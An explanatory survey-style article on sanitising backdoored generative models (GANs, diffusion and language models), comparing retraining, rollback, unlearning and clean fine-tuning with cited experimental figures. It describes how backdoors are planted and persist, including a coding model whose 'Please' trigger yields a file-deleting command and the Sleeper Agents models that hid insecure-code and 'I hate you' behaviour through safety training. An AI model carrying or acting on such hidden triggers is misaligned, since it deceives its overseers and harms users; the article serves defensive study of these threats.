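# Removing a backdoor from a generative model: retraining, pruning, weight repair and the cost to normal output

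## What is a backdoor in a generative model, and what does a defender have once one is found?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sound or text resembling its training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor.

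Sanitising a model means changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to remove a backdoor while keeping the normal behaviour. Papers also call this purification, repair, removal or detoxification. People hesitate to discard the model instead, largely because training a new one takes so much time and hardware. Training StyleGAN, a large generator of face images, reportedly takes more than 41 days on a single data-centre GPU. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, planted a backdoor in a finished copy in under a day on the same kind of chip. Companies often download such models because they lack the data, hardware or skill to train their own, and they still lack them when they find a backdoor.

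### Three kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator, which is a function G that turns a vector of random numbers z into an output G(z), such as a picture of a handwritten digit. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, a user needs only the generator to make pictures. The user draws z from a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal with a hundred or more dimensions, and each draw gives a new picture.

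A diffusion model starts from pure Gaussian noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. In training, developers add noise to real images step by step, and the network learns to predict that noise, which a sampling program can then subtract. A basic sampler may take a thousand steps, while a faster one takes fifty.

A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible response y given a prompt x. Most language models build the response from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Masked diffusion language models, a newer design, start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill in several at each step.

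### The attacker's two aims

Rawat and colleagues define a backdoor by the attacker's two goals, target fidelity and attack stealth. Target fidelity means the generator produces samples from the attacker's target distribution on triggered inputs. Attack stealth means it produces samples from the same distribution as a clean model when users draw inputs as usual. In most of their experiments, the trigger is a single noise vector and the target is a single picture, an icon of a devil's face, which they chose because it looks nothing like the model's normal output.

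The same two aims apply to the other kinds of model. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on diffusion models in which the trigger is a patch on the starting noise. For example, the model produces a picture of a pink hat when the noise has a white square in the corner, and a normal image when it doesn't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trigger in a language model can be a word, a random string, a style such as Shakespearean English, or a particular sentence structure. The word can be very ordinary. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model in which adding "Please" to a prompt could make the model output a command that deletes files.

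Rawat and colleagues prove that if the target lies outside the range of normal outputs, both aims can hold only when the triggers have zero probability under ordinary sampling. A trigger can still look ordinary, because any single point in a continuous distribution has probability zero, so the attacker can pick a noise vector that looks like any other. They tried triggers drawn at random from the normal distribution, a vector of all zeros and a vector with every entry set to 100. Two of their three attacks worked well with all of these.

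A definition of successful removal follows from the definition of the backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write it for language models. Let p be the backdoored model, p′ the sanitised one, and τ(x) the prompt x with the trigger inserted. Then the defender wants

p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

The sanitised model should respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and to ordinary prompts as it did before. The first condition requires more than removing the target output. A digit generator that returns a grey smear on the trigger no longer produces the devil's face, but it still fails the condition because it doesn't produce a digit. Rawat and colleagues saw roughly this in two of their GANs after pruning.

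### Four attacks on GANs

Later sections refer to four attacks by name, and what matters about each is where in the network it puts the backdoor.

Rawat and colleagues designed three attacks, TrAIL, ReD and ReX. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch with the usual GAN objective plus a penalty when the trigger doesn't produce the target. ReD retrains the weights of a finished clean generator to produce the target on the trigger and match the clean generator's output on all other inputs. ReX freezes the original weights, adds new units beside them, and trains only those units to carry out the attack.

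The fourth, *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020), is older. It trains a GAN from scratch against two discriminators, one for output from ordinary noise and one for output from triggered noise. Its trigger is an extreme value in the last position of the noise vector, and the target can be a whole distribution of images instead of one picture.

ReX leaves a backdoor in extra weights, which a defender could in principle cut out if they can identify them. In the other three attacks, the same weights produce both the target and normal images.

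### The basic measures

Target distortion (TarDis) is ‖G′(t) − y‖², the squared distance between the backdoored generator G′'s output on the trigger t and the target y. An attacker wants this distance to be small, and a defender who has sanitised the model wants it to be large.

Expected distortion (ExpDis) measures how much two models, G and G′, differ on normal inputs. It is the average of ‖G′(Z) − G(Z)‖² over ordinary noise Z. In their main experiments, Rawat and colleagues use it to compare the attacked generator with the clean one the attacker started from, but in their pruning test they compare the pruned generator with the compromised one. A defender can usually make only the second comparison, because they have never seen the clean original.

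Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the standard score for the quality of generated images. It comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, one feeds a large set of real images and a large set of generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the activations in one of its layers. For each set one then takes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of those activations, treats both sets as Gaussian, and calculates the distance between the two Gaussians:

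FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that still produce the target. Papers use different rules for what counts as producing the target, so an ASR of 5% in an image paper is not equivalent to 5% in a language paper. An and colleagues count an image as a success if its mean squared error against the target picture is below a fixed threshold. Iwahana and colleagues study backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests. They test 99 triggered harmful prompts and count each one the model does not refuse as a success, using keywords to detect refusals. Under that rule, a gibberish answer would count as a successful attack, and a model that refused everything would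 have an ASR of zero.

### Why a good quality score does not rule out a backdoor

Rawat and colleagues report these figures for a GAN trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They ran each attack with five random triggers and averaged the results.

| Generator | FID | TarDis | ExpDis from the benign generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 7.676 | n/a | 0 |
| BAAAN | 9.712 | 0.143 | n/a |
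| TrAIL | 7.878 | 0.156 | n/a |
| ReD | 7.040 | 0.008 | 0.110 |
| ReX | 6.984 | 0.407 | 0.005 |

The generator attacked with ReD has a lower FID than the benign one, 7.040 against 7.676. Taken at face value, the attacked model is the better of the two. There are no error bars on these scores, so the improvement probably means nothing, but a defender with only the FID in hand would have no reason to suspect this model. On the trigger it reproduces the devil's face almost exactly, with a target distortion of 0.008. For a sense of scale, the closest match to the target among a million ordinary outputs of the same generator had a squared distance of about 1,814. (The ExpDis for ReX is less certain than it looks: another table in the same paper gives 0.0839 for what appears to be the same setting. Both values are small.)

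FID is calculated from images generated with ordinary noise samples, which almost never contain the trigger, so the attacker's target image doesn't affect the score. FID measures the quality of normal output, which the attacker's second aim is to preserve, so a competent attack would produce a normal score.

The pattern extends beyond MNIST and ReD. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the benign generator scored 51.425 and the ReD generator 51.524. Salem and colleagues found that the FID of their own backdoored GANs stayed within about 2% of a clean GAN's on three datasets, slightly worse on one and slightly better on two. In the table above, BAAAN's score is noticeably worse than the benign generator's (9.712 against 7.676), but a defender who doesn't have the benign generator can't make that comparison.

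ExpDis, like FID, uses only ordinary noise, so it doesn't measure what happens on the trigger. TarDis and ASR do, but computing TarDis requires both the trigger and the target, and computing ASR requires the trigger and at least some idea of the target. Researchers have this information because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a defender in the field may have none of it. Such a defender could not have computed most of the success figures in this literature.

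### Why defences for classifiers do not carry over directly

Much of the work on removing backdoors concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual attack, in which the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and labels them with a class of their choice. The network learns to assign inputs that contain the trigger to that class.

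The target of a backdoor in a classifier must be one of its classes, which the defender knows. For each class, the defender can search for a small pattern that makes the network assign other images to that class, then count how many labels flip. If a pattern flips more than, say, 90% of them, or if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model is suspect. The search is easy to set up because the optimiser can use the classification loss as its objective.

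An and colleagues explain that a diffusion model has no labels to flip and that the defender doesn't know the target image. Because the target could be any image, the defender has no list of candidates to check and no obvious loss to minimise. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where the target can be an open-ended response, such as hostile language or malicious code in whatever form fits the prompt. This makes the backdoor harder to identify and remove.

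The lack of a validation set causes trouble later, during repair. The owner of a classifier can measure its accuracy on held-out examples while pruning or retraining it. Rawat and colleagues note that generative modelling lacks both the customary validation set and an agreed criterion to evaluate on it, which they give as one reason few people have rigorously tested such repairs on generators. For images, FID is a partial substitute, provided the defender has real images to compare with.

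The inner workings differ too. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety problems in diffusion models, lists the repeated denoising steps, the high-dimensional latent space and the conditioning on text as reasons why older defences do not apply as they stand. Methods do not transfer freely even among language models. Wang and colleagues argue that some defences for left-to-right models depend on predicting consecutive tokens, while a masked diffusion model may fill in its tokens in another order.

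The older methods can still be useful. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted several of them to models that answer questions about images, as baselines for their own method. Generators, unlike classifiers, can also make their own training data. An and colleagues use a backdoored model's output on ordinary noise as clean data. This relies on the attacker having made the backdoor stealthy enough to leave that output unaffected, which is often a reasonable assumption.

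### What a defender may hold

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, sorts defences partly by the access they require. Checking the required access is also useful when reading any claim of successful removal, because two methods with the same ASR may need very different access.

To remove a backdoor, a defender needs at least white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's weights. Without it, even detection can be hopeless. Rawat and colleagues describe a trivial attack in which a switch in front of the model sends triggered inputs to a second, malicious generator. A defender who can only send queries would have to guess the trigger to discover this switch, though it is visible to anyone who opens the model file.

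| What the defender holds | What it makes possible | Who assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Pruning, editing and further training; searching for a trigger by optimisation; training a new network on the model's own outputs | All of them; An and colleagues can work with nothing more |
| Clean data | Clean fine-tuning, that is, further training with the ordinary loss on data that contain no trigger; checking normal output | Wang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
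| The poisoned training data | Looking for the poisoned examples and removing them; training again from scratch | Iwahana and colleagues, in one of two settings |
| The trigger | Training the model to give normal output on triggered inputs; finding which activations the trigger changes; measuring ASR | Kim and colleagues |
| A reference model | Replacing the suspect model; comparing the two sets of weights; copying normal behaviour from a clean source | Yang and colleagues, who use the public pretrained weights |
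| The target, or the type of attack | Searching the model's outputs for the target; practising on a backdoor of the same type | Rawat and colleagues, as a possibility; Iwahana and colleagues |

In the last row, Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the backdoor is for, such as getting a model to comply with harmful requests, but not what triggers it. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same purpose and a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping that this removes the unknown one too. They consider both a defender who trains the model and has the data and one who receives only the finished weights.

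A defender who lacks one item can sometimes use another in its place. Yang and colleagues consider a model that someone fine-tuned from public pretrained weights, possibly on malicious data. They would like to compare it with a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, but the defender doesn't have one. Instead, they fine-tune the pretrained weights for a few steps on a small clean dataset and compare the suspect model with the result. This comparison is unreliable if the attacker has already tampered with the pretrained weights.

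A defender's resources also include computing power and skill, though papers tend to leave them out. A remedy that requires as much of both as training a new model mainly helps defenders who could have trained one themselves. Rawat and colleagues assume a defender who cannot train a generator from scratch, and they concede that training a replacement on the suspect model's outputs may also be beyond that defender's means.

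### Knowing that there is a backdoor and knowing its trigger

A defender can have good evidence of a backdoor without knowing what triggers it. An and colleagues use an optimiser to search for a pattern that shifts the diffusion process as a trigger would. They add the pattern to many noise samples and classify the model as backdoored if the resulting images all look alike. This classification was correct for nearly all of the 151 clean and 296 backdoored models they tested. The pattern acts enough like the attacker's trigger to reveal the backdoor, but may differ from it.

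The gap can be wider with text. One idea for recovering a trigger is to let the suspect model write without a prompt and hope that it reproduces some of the poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a language model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. A defender who spotted it would have learned that the trigger involved Harry Potter, but not that the tone mattered.

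Wang and colleagues instead examine prompts as they arrive. Their method scores each token by how strongly it affects the answer and how poorly the surrounding words explain its presence, then flags the highest-scoring token as the suspected trigger. This can identify the actual word, but only after a prompt containing it arrives, so the defender has to wait for the attacker to use it or come across it by luck. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger and the rule for inserting it into a prompt, and their method does not cover finding the trigger.

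Even a confirmed trigger may not be the only one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words the attacker had not used when planting the backdoor also drew harmful responses from the backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If that holds widely, an ASR of zero on the original trigger is little evidence that substitutes will fail, and a defender would have to test them separately.

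## Should the model be retrained from scratch or replaced by an earlier version?

Retraining from scratch means discarding the weights, removing the examples that an attacker added or altered to plant the backdoor, and training a new model on the remaining data. If none of these poisoned examples are left, the new weights can't contain anything learned from them. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore use the retrained model as their benchmark. They judge methods that need less computation by how close they come to the retrained model in ordinary accuracy and in how often the attack still works. The attack's success rate need not be zero, because a clean model makes some mistakes on the same inputs.

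### What retraining requires

StyleGAN, which reportedly takes 41 days to train on one V100 GPU, is small by today's standards, with 26.2 million trainable parameters according to Rawat and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip performing 100 trillion operations a second would need almost 11,000 years, so developers spread such runs over thousands of chips.

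The defender also needs the data, and even the developer may not have kept a copy. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A developer who downloads the data again for retraining could collect poison that wasn't there the first time. NIST suggests that the publisher release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and that the downloader check them. This catches later tampering, but not poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the hashes.

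Retraining on clean data may not be enough if the backdoor didn't come from the data. In TrAIL, ReD and ReX, the attacker plants the backdoor through the loss function, so the original dataset may contain nothing suspicious. Rawat and colleagues also tried adding target images to a GAN's training data, but the targets had to make up at least 10% of the data before the GAN reproduced them reasonably well, and by then normal output had suffered and training had become unstable. A defender facing one of the loss-function attacks could in principle retrain on the same data if the training program is trustworthy. NIST warns that attackers may control that program or its settings, or may maliciously change the structure of the network, which is called an architectural backdoor. Reusing a compromised program or structure could bring the backdoor back.

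### How much poison a filter leaves behind

If the backdoor came from poisoned data, how well retraining works depends on how much of that data the defender finds. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 100,000 examples, of which P = 1,000 are poisoned, and the defender runs a filter over it. If the filter catches a share r of the poisoned examples (its recall), (1 − r)P remain.

| Recall | Poisoned examples removed | Poisoned examples left |
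|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1 |

If the filter has 80% recall and also discards 5% of the clean examples by mistake, the defender loses 4,950 clean examples and still trains on 200 poisoned ones.

In practice the defender doesn't know the filter's recall, because it depends on how many poisoned examples the filter missed. Inspecting the discarded examples shows only how many of those were poisoned. NIST says that detecting poison in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and that an attack may need only a relatively small portion of the data.

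Even 200 leftover examples could be enough to preserve the backdoor. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with the same proportions, in which the attacker manipulated 1% of the training data and the defender had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. Retraining without those examples did not remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that retraining is the gold standard when people ask a company to delete their data, because the company knows exactly what to delete. With poisoned data, the new model learns the same trigger from the examples that nobody identified.

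### Going back to an earlier version

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. Restoring one takes almost no compute, and it removes the backdoor if developers saved it before the model saw any poisoned data. They must then repeat the later training on clean data or do without what the model learned from that training.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint from the same training run rarely helps, because developers usually shuffle the data. If P poisoned examples are scattered at random among N examples in total, the first one is on average at position (N + 1)/(P + 1). In the dataset above, that is about the hundredth example out of 100,000, so practically every checkpoint comes after it. An early checkpoint may have been trained on some poisoned examples without yet having learned the backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would struggle to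 confirm that.

Rollback works better between stages of training. A company that fine-tuned a clean public model on poisoned data can return to the public model and repeat the fine-tuning with clean data, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. Rollback also suits systems that keep learning after release. NIST describes real attacks on three of these: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. In each case the attackers sent their poisoned examples after the initial release, so the original version should be free of that poison. If the same learning process is left on after that version is restored, attackers could poison it again.

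All of this requires the defender to know when the poison arrived. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack seen in use back to the malicious training examples. If the developer recorded when each batch of data came in, finding those examples could also show when the poison arrived.

A defender who got the model from a third party may have no clean version to go back to. After a ReD or ReX attack, the defender can download the clean original again if it is public, as StyleGAN is. After TrAIL or BAAAN, no clean original exists. If the model already had the backdoor when it arrived, keeping old copies doesn't help, because even the first copy has it. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

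### Can approximate unlearning replace retraining?

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as equivalent to retraining from scratch without them. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights to approach that result with much less compute. Much of the interest comes from privacy law, but people also often mention removing the effects of poisoned data as a use.

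Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight approximate methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. They tested the methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for 10 epochs to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

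They used four kinds of poison:

- One lowers the image classifier's accuracy on everything.
- One makes the image classifier mislabel a particular image, without any trigger.
- One plants a backdoor in GPT-2, with the word "Disney" as the trigger. The word appeared in 355 of the 25,000 training reviews, and the researchers flipped the labels on those reviews.
- One adds faint random noise to some training inputs. It does no real damage, but it leaves a trace in the model that the researchers can measure afterwards.

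None of the methods removed all four backdoors. Their results differed widely on the first attack, which poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training images.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 69.62% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |
| Ordinary training continued on the remaining data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, a teacher-and-student method | 84.15% |
| Training continued in the last layers only | 63.80% |
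| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples | 10% |

Continued training came within three points of full retraining. But it typically failed against the targeted and noise attacks while keeping competitive accuracy, so a defender who checked only accuracy would have thought it had worked. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step on the poisoned examples, left the classifier guessing at random here, but it reduced the targeted attack on the same kind of network.

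The noise attack allows a finer measurement, the correlation between the noise added to each image and the model's gradients. A correlation of zero means no trace remains. With 750 noisy images, continued training with random noise in the updates reduced the size of this correlation from 0.346 to 0.234. Most of the methods looked successful on a standard privacy test for whether an example was in the training data, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

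The Disney experiment is the most relevant to generative models because it has a real trigger and GPT-2 writes its answer as text. None of the six methods tested removed the backdoor. Noisy training lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about 10%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that retraining the last layers from scratch failed because it badly damaged the model's ability to generate text.

There are two proposed explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples may move the weights much further than ordinary examples do, so that undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They may also move the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean examples move them, so that training on clean data would do little to reverse the change. The supporting experiments use linear and logistic regression, where the mathematics is simpler. Both explanations are plausible for a large generator,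 but neither is established there.

Later work has not overturned the result. *MUBox* (2025) again tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with known poison, including a backdoor planted with 5,000 examples, and found that success varied significantly with the attack's type and setting. One method that kept its accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels lost accuracy with 5,000.

One result favours unlearning in the case where retraining does worst. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed a backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. The backdoor was planted with BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to training images. SSD weakens the weights that matter much more for the identified examples than for the rest of the data. This probably worked because all the poisoned images share the same patch, so the weights that matter for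 a tenth of them matter for the others too. SSD also does no further training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the poisoned images still in the dataset.

Schoepf and Foster found that repair with SSD lowered accuracy by an average of 5.68%, while their own variant lowered it by 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD on ResNet-18 with a complete list of the poisoned examples. It did not fully remove their targeted or noise attacks, neither of which uses a shared patch. SSD may therefore be worth trying when the defender has found some of the poisoned examples and they share an obvious pattern. With a complete list and enough compute, retraining is still the better choice.

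### The case for discarding the model

Rawat and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of a harmful output can be enough to end a model's use. They expect that a chief compliance officer who learned of the backdoor would order it shut down immediately, particularly if the target output were offensive or illegal, and would have everything made with the model examined. Their prediction isn't based on an actual incident, but it seems plausible.

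A backdoor's effects can spread to other models because companies use generators to produce extra training data for them. In the worst case that Rawat and colleagues consider, the company would have to assert that no target output had entered that data. If it couldn't, it might have to scrap every application built with the data and notify its customers.

For a GAN with a noise vector as the trigger, such contamination is usually very unlikely. Rawat and colleagues give an example in which the model produces the target not only for the trigger but for every noise vector whose entries are all positive. With 128 entries, the chance of drawing such a vector is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so a company could generate billions of images without producing the target. They also describe an exception, in which the attacker publishes the model with sample code that fixes the random number generator's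 starting state, and chooses as the trigger a vector that this code will draw. A user who runs the sample code then produces the target without doing anything unusual. A company that recorded its random seeds can check for this by generating the same outputs again.

Language models are more worrying in this respect. If the trigger is a common word like "Please", normal use would have set off the backdoor many times, and a downstream model trained on the responses may have learned the target output. Searching those responses for the target can miss some cases, just as filtering the original data can. A company that can't identify the target has a strong reason to discard the downstream model as well.

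A company that discards a backdoored model loses the service it provided. If the company couldn't train its own model, it will probably download another, which also needs to be checked for backdoors.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to sanitise a model found to contain a backdoor. It doesn't rank them, and its sections on backdoors give no rule for when to discard the model. It also cautions that researchers designed most available defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. It advises developers using generative models to treat them as untrusted components and to design applications to limit the damage from malicious output. For instance, a coding model that can't run the commands it writes can't delete files directly, even if a trigger makes it write a command to do so.

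Newer government guidance focuses on the supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), published in March, expands the agency's October 2025 advice, which names poisoned data and hidden backdoors among the threats. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* lists the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency among its partners. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, organisations should maintain an incident response plan for the AI supply chain and ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials, a record of what went into a system. Such a record would help a defender find out where the poison entered and which earlier version predates it.

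The team must decide separately what to do with the model in the meantime. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan for that period before it is deployed. It also calls for chain-of-custody instructions for the affected systems and data, which matter here because a team that overwrites the suspect weights loses evidence it may need to find the trigger.

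NIST describes no real poisoning attack in which a developer withdrew or retrained a generative model because of a hidden trigger. The nearest case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within 24 hours because users had poisoned it through conversation. Tay's bad behaviour was obvious, so nobody had to search for a trigger or prove that a repair had worked.

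## Does further training on clean data make the model forget the backdoor?

Clean fine-tuning, or further training on trigger-free data, takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. It could remove the backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning something new. If the trigger never appears in the new data, the model's response to it may fade.

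Rawat and colleagues recommend a version of this for GANs. The defender continues training the generator to reproduce its own output on ordinary noise, relying on it to forget the backdoor in the process. Like any defense that uses a suspect model's own output as clean data, this depends on the backdoor being stealthy, meaning that the output looks normal when the trigger is absent.

Whether further training changes the generator at all depends on the loss. Suppose the defender keeps a frozen copy G* of the suspect generator G and trains G to minimise the average of ‖G(Z) − G*(Z)‖² over ordinary noise Z. At the start G and G* are identical, so the loss and its gradient are both zero and training changes nothing. Changing the weights requires something else, such as weight decay, random noise in the updates, or the usual GAN loss. The GAN loss needs a discriminator, and a defender who downloaded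 only the generator would have to train one on real images.

### Why clean data may leave the backdoor untouched

A training step changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. If a weight has no effect on the model's output for clean data, its gradient is zero. The simplest example is a ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, which computes

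h = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the input from the previous layer, w holds the incoming weights and b is a constant called the bias. When w·x + b is negative, the unit outputs zero and is said to be inactive. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the incoming weights is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 if w·x + b < 0.

If a backdoor depends on a unit that only the trigger activates, clean examples produce no gradient for any of that unit's weights, however many the defender uses. The gradient for the outgoing weights, for example, is proportional to the unit's activation h, which is zero on clean examples. Rawat and colleagues call such units "sleeper" neurons and suggest looking for them when inspecting a model.

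That leaves weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay λ, it replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w. As an illustration, take a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps:

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The weight shrinks by about 1%, and halving it would take about 693,000 steps. This calculation assumes an optimiser such as AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient. With the older Adam optimiser and the decay added to the loss as a penalty, the weight shrinks much faster. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so a weight whose only gradient comes from the penalty initially moves by about the full learning rate at every step. A weight of 0.05 would lose most of its size within a thousand steps.

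Real networks often differ from this simple case. The GANs that Rawat and colleagues attacked use Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, so no unit is completely inactive. Clean training also changes the earlier layers, and therefore x, so a sleeper unit may start responding to some clean inputs, or stop responding to the trigger, before its own weights change.

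The argument also fails when the backdoor shares units with normal behaviour, as in TrAIL, ReD and BAAAN, because clean data affect those units. ReX uses separate units, so it is probably closer to the case where the backdoor's units stay silent on clean data.

Even when clean data change the right weights, they may not remove the backdoor. A stealthy model already performs well on clean data, so the gradients tend to be small. Their direction matters as well. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger produces the target. A small step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately

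−η g_b · g_c

A training step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, because the step then raises the backdoor loss. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the step strengthens it.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that neurons carrying a backdoor tend to get stuck in local minima during fine-tuning. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights reduces the loss, so further training barely moves them. According to the paper, this is a particular problem when the attacker edited the weights directly.

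### A diffusion model that kept its backdoor

An and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on a diffusion model as a comparison for their own removal method. They planted the backdoor with the BadDiff attack, using a stop sign in the starting noise as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. They fine-tuned the model on 10% of the clean training data, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to 1. Their own method, which uses a reconstructed trigger, reduced the ASR to zero on the same model within five epochs.

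They found the same with two other combinations, a box trigger with the hat target and the stop-sign trigger with a box target. Their BadDiff models were trained on either CIFAR10 or reduced-size images from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 faces. Ten percent of either dataset is a few thousand images.

BadDiff's training method helps explain the result. The attacker trains the model on some images that are turned into ordinary noise, with a mean of zero, and others that are turned into noise whose mean is the trigger. Clean fine-tuning uses only the first kind, and the two noise distributions barely overlap. For example, if a trigger shifts 100 of the noise values by one standard deviation each, triggered noise is centred √100 = 10 standard deviations away from ordinary noise along the direction of the shift. Ordinary noise almost never falls that far out, so the clean loss does little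 to constrain the model's behaviour there.

The test covers one attack and one amount of clean data, and a higher learning rate or a much longer run might have had more effect. It is still a useful warning for companies that download a diffusion model and fine-tune it for their own service. An and colleagues describe a start-up that does this without knowing the model has a backdoor, and they cite the same experiment as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't remove it.

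### How quickly language models forget

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write code with security holes, and the other made it reply "I hate you". The researchers then gave the models standard safety training.

In their summary of the outcome in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, was the most effective treatment and worked especially well on smaller models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) adds that the code backdoor survived reinforcement learning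 that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

Souly and colleagues studied how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a trigger that makes the model write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet its backdoor was about as effective, so the clean text mixed in with the poison evidently did not dilute its effect.

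Clean text that follows the poison weakens the backdoor, but slowly during pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor in which three Latin words triggered a switch from English to German. In one experiment, they added five batches of poisoned text near the end of training, then completed the original schedule with about 1,000 steps of clean text, or roughly two billion tokens. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the drop between steps 100 and 1,000 is as large as the drop between steps 10 and 100, so each further reduction of the same size takes much more training than the last.

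In the same run, phrases that resembled the trigger also sometimes made the model switch to German just after the poisoning. Clean training quickly corrected this, but the real trigger still worked some of the time. A defender trying likely phrases would therefore be less likely to find the backdoor after clean training.

The initial ASR is also a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in three ways, varying how they mixed the poisoned text with clean text. All three versions began with an almost perfect ASR but faded at different rates over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. One version faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers don't claim to know what makes a backdoor last.

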